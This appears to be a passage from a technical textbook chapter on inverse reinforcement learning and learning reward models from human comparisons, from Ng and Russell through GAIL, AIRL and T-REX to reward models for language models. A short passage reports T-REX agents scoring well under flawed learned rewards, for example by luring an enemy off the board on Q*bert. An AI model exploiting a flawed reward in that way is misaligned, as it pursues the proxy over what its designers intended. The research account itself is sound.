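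The reward found by the linear programme still makes the observed policy optimal, so it is adequate for reproducing the behaviour in the same environment. Its exact values matter when someone interprets them as the agent's preferences or uses them to plan in an environment with different trade-offs. Ng and Russell present the two criteria as heuristics, and other criteria might work equally well.

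### Three algorithms

Their first algorithm, the linear programme, is for a small number of states and a policy that the observer knows completely. Their second handles a state space too large to list, such as the continuous positions and speeds of a car. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, as inverse reward design does, so the observer only has to find the weights. The value of a state is then also a weighted sum with the same weights, so the problem remains a linear programme.

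The third algorithm is for the usual case in practice, where the observer has only recorded trajectories. It begins with random weights and one random policy. It estimates the return of the expert and of each policy on its list, then chooses the weights that make the expert's return exceed the others by as much as possible. Next it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats. If the new policy beats the expert under the guessed reward, the guess can't be right, and the next weights must be chosen with that policy in the comparison. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps like this. The loop takes a lot of computation because every pass includes a complete reinforcement learning problem.

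Ng and Russell demonstrated the algorithms on simple problems, some with a finite number of states and some continuous. In one problem, only one state had a reward. As they increased $\lambda$, fewer states had a nonzero inferred reward. Their penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, so this problem was an easy test of the method.

### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning also alternates between estimating a reward function and computing an optimal policy for it. Its goal is to find a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, not to recover that function.

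They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. In the two-state world, we can use one feature that is 1 only in A and another that is 1 only in B. An expert who starts in A, switches to B and stays there has feature expectations $(1, 9)$. With weights of 0 and 1, the return is 9, as before.

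Now suppose the learner finds a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. The difference in return is at most

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w^* \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

This holds for every set of weights of the permitted size, including the true weights, even if they are unknown. Two policies that produce the same amounts of everything the reward could depend on must earn the same reward.

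The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a total length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is no more than $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

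If the first policy in the two-state world is to stay in A forever, its feature expectations are $(10, 0)$. The weights that best separate these from the expert's $(1, 9)$ are about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B. The best policy for these weights goes to B and stays there, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. The weights point in the same direction as the −1 and 1 from the linear programme, and a constraint again sets their size.

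In larger problems, the algorithm returns a list of policies. For any permitted reward, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert, but which one may depend on the reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the algorithm can compute a mixture that picks a policy at random at the start of each run and matches the expert on average. For example, if a driver divides her time equally between two lanes, a mixture could imitate her by staying in one lane for half of all trips and in the other lane for the rest. If the features record only lanes, the driver and the mixture earn the same average reward under every permitted reward function.

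Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, since the learner only has to match the expert's performance. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, performance falls in proportion to the largest error in approximating it. The choice of features therefore matters a lot. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward for driving may be something like "personal happiness", which is hard to compute from the positions of cars.

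### Grid maps and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on 128-by-128 maps with randomly drawn rewards, giving it trajectories from an optimal expert. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. Their theoretical guarantee requires far more. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 400,000 trajectories to guarantee getting within 5% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence.

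Three methods that copied behaviour needed far more demonstrations than IRL. One repeated the expert's action in cells where it had seen the expert and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each 16-by-16 block, and never reached the expert's level because such rules are too crude. The setup favoured IRL, because the IRL learner knew the transition probabilities and the blocks within which the reward was constant, while the simplest copying method couldn't generalise from one cell to its neighbour.

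The second experiment used a simulated highway, where the car drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, looked at the resulting policies and selected one. The table shows how much of the time the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in collision, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the policy.

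| Demonstrated style | Demonstrator in collision | Learned policy in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

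The learned policies resemble the demonstrations, and the signs of the weights mostly make sense. The last row shows why Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the weights themselves are correct. A driver who ignores other cars should have a collision weight of 0, but the inferred weight is slightly positive. The inferred weights for the left and right lanes are −0.28 and −0.51, although the demonstrator never entered either lane and the style includes no preference between them.

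No true reward existed for any of the five styles, so the researchers judged the results by eye. They also ran the learned policies in the same simulator that had produced the demonstrations. The experiment shows that IRL can reproduce a style from two minutes of driving, but it doesn't test whether the inferred rewards would still produce that style in a car that handled differently.

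## How does inverse reinforcement learning handle imperfect demonstrators and large problems?

Ng and Russell's algorithms assume that the expert never takes an inferior action. The version that works from recorded trajectories also has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every reward function it considers. This makes the algorithms poorly suited to modeling, for example, a taxi driver, who sometimes misses a turn and works in a city with hundreds of thousands of road segments. Researchers first accounted for mistakes by giving each one a probability, then looked for ways to avoid most of the planning.

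### Why one mistake breaks the optimality assumption

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world starts in A 100 times, switches to B 88 times and stays in A 12 times. If we assume every action is optimal, each switch implies that $R(B) \ge R(A)$ and each stay implies that $R(A) \ge R(B)$. Both can hold only if the rewards are equal, in which case any behaviour is optimal. Even a single stay would force this conclusion, despite the 88 switches. More data doesn't help, because a larger dataset contains more mistakes.

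Abbeel and Ng's method tolerates an expert's mistakes because it only matches the expert's feature totals. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching an imperfect demonstrator requires a mixture of policies, and that many mixtures match equally well. Abbeel and Ng's method has no rule for choosing among them.

### The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

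The usual solution is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and following the best policy afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. The more return a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Most reward models trained on comparisons use the same formula, with whole trajectories in place of actions.

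When there are two actions, only the difference between their values matters. In state A, switching is worth $0.9 \times (R(B) - R(A))$ more than staying, provided B is the better state. The formula then gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{switch})}{P(\text{stay})} = \beta \times 0.9 \times \bigl(R(B) - R(A)\bigr).$$

For a demonstrator who switches 88% of the time, the left side is $\log(0.88/0.12)$, so $\beta$ times the difference in reward is about 2. Perfect behaviour could only show that B is at least as good as A, while the rate of mistakes also indicates how much better it is. But the same 88% could come from a difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2, or from a difference of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.2. The data determine only the product, so anyone who wants the size of the reward has to assume a value for $\beta$ or measure it in some other way.

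Mistakes can also reveal preferences that perfect behaviour doesn't, such as the one between A and C in the world with a third state. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other. If a demonstrator who usually moves to B mistakenly moves to C twice as often as to A, then the reward for C is higher than the reward for A by $\log 2 / (0.9\beta)$, or about $0.77/\beta$.

These inferences require the mistakes to be random in the way the formula describes. If a demonstrator misjudges the same thing every time, the formula will treat the error as a preference.

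### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use this choice model to give every possible reward function a probability, instead of picking a single one. They start from a prior $P(R)$, which might express the belief that most states have rewards near zero, or that a few goal states have high rewards. They then multiply it by the probability of each observed action:

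$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i; R)\right)}{\sum_{a} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a; R)\right)}$$

Multiplying the probabilities treats the actions as independent evidence. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows a fixed policy and tries to earn reward rather than explore.

For example, suppose that B's reward exceeds A's by 1, 0 or −1, with equal prior probability, and that $\beta$ is 2.2. We then see a demonstrator in A switch three times and stay once. The probability of these choices is $0.88^3 \times 0.12$, or 0.082, if the difference is 1, 0.0625 if it is 0, and 0.0015 if it is −1. The posterior probabilities are therefore 56%, 43% and 1%. If we had assumed perfect behaviour, only a difference of 0 would have been possible.

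With many states, the posterior has to be sampled. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and accepts or rejects each step based on how probable the new reward function is compared with the old one. Calculating that probability normally requires solving a planning problem. To save work, PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current reward function and checks whether it is still optimal after the step. If not, PolicyWalk plans again, which usually takes only a few rounds of improvement.

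The Bayesian version also helps to explain Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, which had looked arbitrary. The penalty in effect encodes a belief, held before seeing the data, that rewards are probably near zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert is optimal and the policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior of this kind.

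Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and the resulting policies substantially more accurately. It assumes that experts choose actions according to the Boltzmann formula, which neither expert did, so it can work despite at least these departures from its assumptions.

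### Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

Applying the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places. One has its own road from the start, while the other two share a first road and split later. The formula predicts that half of the drivers take the first route and a quarter take each of the others. The probabilities can change on the way back because drivers reach the junctions in a different order.

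Their alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and let $\tilde{f}$ be the average totals in the demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories have expected feature totals equal to $\tilde{f}$. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau)$, which spreads probability as evenly as this constraint allows. Any other choice would add preferences among trajectories that the constraint doesn't imply.

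To find this distribution, we can introduce one multiplier for each feature, collected in a list $\theta$, and another multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights, and $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ is the undiscounted return. A trajectory's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its return, and three equally good routes get a third each. This derivation requires deterministic transitions, so that the demonstrator's actions alone settle which trajectory occurs. The number $\beta$ no longer appears, because the weights absorb it. Halving the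 demonstrator's rewards and doubling $\beta$ would give the same $\theta$.

The weights that make the demonstrations most probable come from the average log-probability, $\theta \cdot \tilde{f} - \log Z(\theta)$. Its gradient is

$$\tilde{f} - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau),$$

the demonstrated features minus the features that the model predicts. If taxi drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. At the best weights the two totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about matching the expert's return applies here as well. With deterministic transitions there is only one peak to climb, so the procedure can't get stuck at an inferior one.

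In the two-state world, an agent that starts in A and makes two moves has four possible trajectories. One never visits B, two visit it once, and one visits it twice. If a visit to B has weight $\theta$, the expected number of visits is $2e^\theta/(1 + e^\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ this is 1, so if the demonstrations average 1.76 visits, the gradient is 0.76 and $\theta$ rises to about 2. The trajectory A, B, B then has probability 77%, the two with one visit have 11% each, and A, A, A has 1%.

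Nobody can list all the trajectories through a real road network, so the algorithm computes the expected features in two passes:

1. Choose initial weights and compute the reward of each state.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task. For each state and action, add up the exponentials of the returns of all trajectories that continue from there.
3. Divide each action's sum by the total for its state to get the probability of the action.
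4. Work forwards from the starting state to find how often the model visits each state.
5. Multiply the visits by the features, subtract the result from the demonstrated totals, and move the weights in that direction.
6. Return to step 2 until the totals match.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The states were the more than 300,000 segments of the road network around Pittsburgh. The researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, circular or noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They described each route with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. To save time, they compared each demonstrated route with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

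The table compares the predictions for the 7,403 test trips. Each method knew where the trip began and ended.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same model's weights, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

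Maximum-margin planning seeks a reward function under which the demonstrated route scores higher than all others by a clear margin, so it works poorly when the demonstrations are imperfect. The maximum-entropy model did significantly better than every alternative, but most of its advantage over the fastest-route baseline came from learning a reward function while allowing for mistakes in the demonstrations. Modelling whole routes instead of single actions added only about two percentage points to the share of trips that were at least 90% correct.

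### Why random transitions need causal entropy

When an action can have several outcomes, a trajectory depends on chance as well as on choice. The 2008 method approximated this by multiplying $\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))$ by the probabilities of the transitions. The approximation works if randomness has little effect on behaviour, but it can otherwise be very inaccurate.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a certain return of 2 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The gamble returns 0.1 on average. The 2008 formula gives the gamble a weight of $0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99$, or about 221, and the certain return a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so it predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 97% of the time. The formula treats winning as an outcome the demonstrator could choose for its high return.

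Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the demonstrator knows at the time. A future state can't influence an action that comes before it. The resulting probabilities come from a backward recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = R(s) + \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad P(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a)$$

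The recursion averages over random outcomes before taking the exponential. In the example, the gamble's weight is now $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 13% of the time.

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum turns the recursion into ordinary planning. This demonstrator's values allow for later mistakes, whereas the values in Ramachandran and Amir's formula assume perfect behaviour after the current action. In the two-state world, both formulas give the same choice probabilities because the same options are available from A and B.

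Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their version on a simulated helicopter, using five poor demonstrations of hovering that they made by adding noise to an optimal controller. Maximum-margin planning learned a cost that led to poor flying. The controller optimized for the cost learned with causal entropy was always at least as good as the demonstrations, and often better. They had already proved this for quadratic costs like the helicopter's, so the test confirmed the theory in a case the proof covered.

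### Learning the reward and the policy together

Maximum-entropy IRL still has to plan through the whole problem after every change to the weights. The backward pass also needs the transition probabilities and a list of states, neither of which is available for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact sum $Z$ with an estimate from trajectories that the robot had tried. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability of trying trajectory $\tau$, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is its return under the current reward function, then

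$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\left(R_\theta(\tau_j)\right)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the robot trying some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories with high returns, since these make up most of the sum. The best sampler would try each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, as would a policy trained on the current reward function with an entropy bonus. Guided cost learning therefore trains the policy alongside the reward function. The robot tries a few trajectories, the algorithm updates the reward function using all the samples so far, and the policy then improves a little under the new reward. This avoids solving a whole planning problem before each reward update.

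The reward function could now be a neural network. Finn and colleagues taught a robot to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. For each task, a person gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm. When the researchers had tried a hand-written cost function for the plate task, the robot cracked a plate. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy learned together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
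|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to reuse the reward. In the pouring task, the finished reward function worked much less well when the cup was in a new position. Finn and colleagues say that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

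### A classifier as the reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) start from the idea that people who will discard the reward anyway might not need to recover one. They prove that IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the reward function, finds a policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does, with later visits discounted. The reward function is only a set of multipliers that enforce this match, so their method, GAIL, tries to match the visits directly.

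It does this with a second neural network, the discriminator, which takes a state and action and outputs the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the expert. The learner collects some trajectories, the discriminator trains for one step to distinguish them from the expert's, and the policy takes a small step towards higher reward, defined as $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. These steps repeat. Generative adversarial networks use the same kind of training to produce realistic images, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

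Suppose the expert and the learner visit state A equally often, but the expert switches 88% of the time and the learner 50%. The best possible discriminator outputs the expert's share of each action. For switching, this is $0.88/(0.88 + 0.50)$, or 0.64, and for staying it is $0.12/(0.12 + 0.50)$, or 0.19. The rewards are therefore 1.02 for switching and 0.22 for staying, so the learner switches more.

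Once the learner also switches 88% of the time, both shares are 0.5 and both rewards are 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) observe in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a discriminator at this optimum outputs 0.5 for every state and action. It measures how the expert differs from one particular learner, and the two no longer differ. A new agent trained on the finished discriminator would get the same reward whatever it did.

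GAIL copies behaviour well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even from small datasets. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with an arm. GAIL removes the inner planning problem, but it still needed about as much simulator experience as training the experts did.

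### Keeping a reward that can be reused

Fu and colleagues wanted the efficiency of GAIL and a reward function at the end. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

At the optimum, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $\exp f(s,a)$ to equal $\pi(a \mid s)$. The learned function $f$ is therefore the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and retains the information.

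It isn't yet a good reward for a changed environment. In the two-state world with the 88% demonstrator, $f$ is −0.13 for switching in A or staying in B, and −2.12 for the other two actions. If someone swaps the controls, an agent that maximises $f$ keeps pressing "switch" in A and never leaves. Fu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

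where $g$ depends only on the state and $h$ can absorb the value of getting somewhere. We can solve for both in the example. The gap of 1.99 between the right and wrong actions must equal $0.9\,(h(B) - h(A))$, so $h$ differs by 2.2 between the states. The two correct actions have the same $f$ and both lead to B, which means that $g$ must also differ by 2.2. This is the reward difference that the Boltzmann formula gave for $\beta = 1$. An agent that plans with $g$ goes to B with either set of controls.

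Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably linked by transitions, and the true reward depends only on the state. The last condition is a serious restriction, and one can't confirm it from the demonstrations.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested whether a reward learned in one environment could train a new agent in another. In a small maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. A second test shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, then retrained it on the reward learned before the change. The robot learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130, while a policy copied by GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward. The learned reward therefore transferred, but the robot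 scored much lower than the 316 it reached when trained on the true reward.

When the environment stayed the same, AIRL without the state-only restriction performed about as well as GAIL. The restriction cut its score on a simulated running robot from 1,840 to 892. A state-only reward can't penalise the actions themselves, which may partly explain the drop. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still describes AIRL's reward as generalising better to changed dynamics, but notes that the method may need a lot of computation.

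### Route recommendation in Google Maps

Google used IRL on a much larger road network. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred a reward for every road segment in a worldwide graph with 200 million states, from the trips of people navigating with the app. To their knowledge, it was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

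A reward function is more practical than a policy here because one reward per road segment works for every destination, while a policy needs a separate choice of turn for each one. Google can compute these rewards in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route when someone asks for directions. Running a learned policy at every junction of every requested route would take too much computation.

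To make training computationally feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and merged road segments that allowed only one way forward. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the computationally demanding maximum-entropy model for the first $H$ steps away from the demonstrated route, then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. It reduces to maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited, to the Bayesian model of single actions when $H = 1$, and essentially to maximum-margin planning when $H = 0$.

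Worldwide, the predicted route exactly matched the real one for 49.6% of car trips, up from 42.8% with a hand-designed reward based on travel time and penalties. The reported relative improvement for motorcycles and other two-wheelers was 24%, but there was no global data for these.

In a comparison on car trips in selected cities, allowing for noisy drivers improved exact matches over maximum-margin planning by 0.5 to almost 4 percentage points, depending on the form of the reward function. The three noisy models differed by less than one point. Replacing a linear reward with the most flexible one added about five points, so at this scale the choice of reward function mattered more than the exact model of drivers' mistakes.

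Matching the routes people took is also an imperfect test of whether the model has found their preferences. All the trips came from people with navigation switched on, so some may have taken a road only because the app suggested it.

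## How is a reward model learned from human comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can already do the task, such as a taxi driver who knows the city, but many people who can't do a task can still tell which of two attempts is better. To turn such judgements into a reward function, we need a choice model that links a person's choice to the rewards of the two options. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952.

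### From a preference to a loss

Suppose the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Many formulas would satisfy this. Bradley and Terry also assumed that odds multiply: if people prefer X to Y by 3 to 1, and Y to Z by 2 to 1, then they prefer X to Z by 6 to 1. Differences in reward add up instead of multiplying, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds must therefore be proportional to the difference in reward, and we can choose the unit of reward so that the two are equal:

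$$\log \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{1 - P(1 \succ 2)} = r_1 - r_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward. If 88% of judges prefer the first option, the rewards differ by $\log(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. The scores could be 2 and 0 or 102 and 100, because adding a constant to every score leaves the difference unchanged. In the earlier choice between A, B, B and A, A, A, whose total rewards are 2 and 0, a judge who follows this model picks the first sequence 88% of the time.

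Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that a person preferred for prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\bigr).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Each training step pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's. The push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

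When 88 judges out of 100 choose the same response, the average loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by about 2. When all 100 agree, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that engineers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

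### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues were not the first to learn a reward from human feedback: Knox and Stone's TAMER and the work of Akrour and colleagues had done so on much simpler tasks. Their own system, which trained the backflipping robot, repeats four steps throughout training:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the predicted reward.
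2. The system selects pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories.
3. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
4. The reward model trains on the comparisons and supplies new rewards to the policy.

A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at its time steps, so a judgement about a whole clip gives evidence about each moment in it. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never exceeds 95%.

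The reward model is an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The researchers rescaled the networks' outputs and averaged them. To choose which pairs people would compare, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and selected the ones on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

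Christiano and colleagues removed cues that would reveal the true reward to the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they let episodes continue after a robot fell over, since the agent would otherwise learn from the ending alone that falling matters.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more between runs. For some tests, the researchers replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which makes learning easier. On Ant, a four-legged robot, agents trained on people's choices did better than agents trained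 on the program's, apparently because the people had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic comparisons came close to or matched training on the real score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agent learned more slowly but eventually got near that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never did. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. With human feedback, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

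These benchmark tests show that a few hundred choices are enough for a network to recover a rule that someone has already put into words, but not that the method can capture a vague goal. For Hopper, the contractors had instructions to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The backflip is better evidence that the method can learn goals that nobody has written as a formula.

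Christiano and colleagues also found that, on the robot tasks, a model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither approach was consistently better. Getting the same results with single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons, because people need some context to understand what they are seeing.

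### Doing better than the demonstrator

Comparisons can also make poor demonstrations useful. Suppose three attempts in the two-state world spend one, two and three of their ten steps in B, and a person ranks them in that order from worst to best. An IRL method that treats the attempts as nearly optimal will infer that A is better, because the agent spent most of its time there. The ranking, however, implies that B is better. The best policy for a reward that fits the ranking stays in B, which none of the attempts did.

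*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss to assign higher total rewards to better demonstrations. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the finished reward. T-REX needs no further human input during this stage, and it doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took.

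For each Atari game, the researchers used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by true score. This gives only 66 pairs, so they cut the demonstrations into thousands of shorter clips and assumed that clips from better demonstrations are better. The table compares the best demonstration with three methods. The cloning method copies behaviour from observations alone, and GAIL is the adversarial imitation method from the previous section.

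| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs. T-REX failed completely on Hero, a maze game with several objectives.

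An agent trained with T-REX can score well even when the learned reward is wrong. On Q\*bert, the learned reward's predictions for new trajectories matched the true scores poorly. The agent still did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones.

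Perfect rankings are also unrealistic, so Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the same demonstrations. The majority judgments agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing on Enduro, where the judgments were least accurate.

On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried ranking the demonstrations without a judge, by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. For the simulated running robot, the best demonstration in the weakest set covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9 with true rankings and 51.4 with rankings by time, while training on the true reward reached 199. Ranking poor demonstrations can therefore help an agent do better than them but still leave it far short of what it achieves with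 the true reward.

### A score for a piece of text

Until 2019, most of these experiments used simulated worlds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer uses these numbers to predict the next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a scalar head, a small layer that outputs a response's score. The reward model starts with what the language model has learned about text, so it only has to learn people's preferences from the comparisons.

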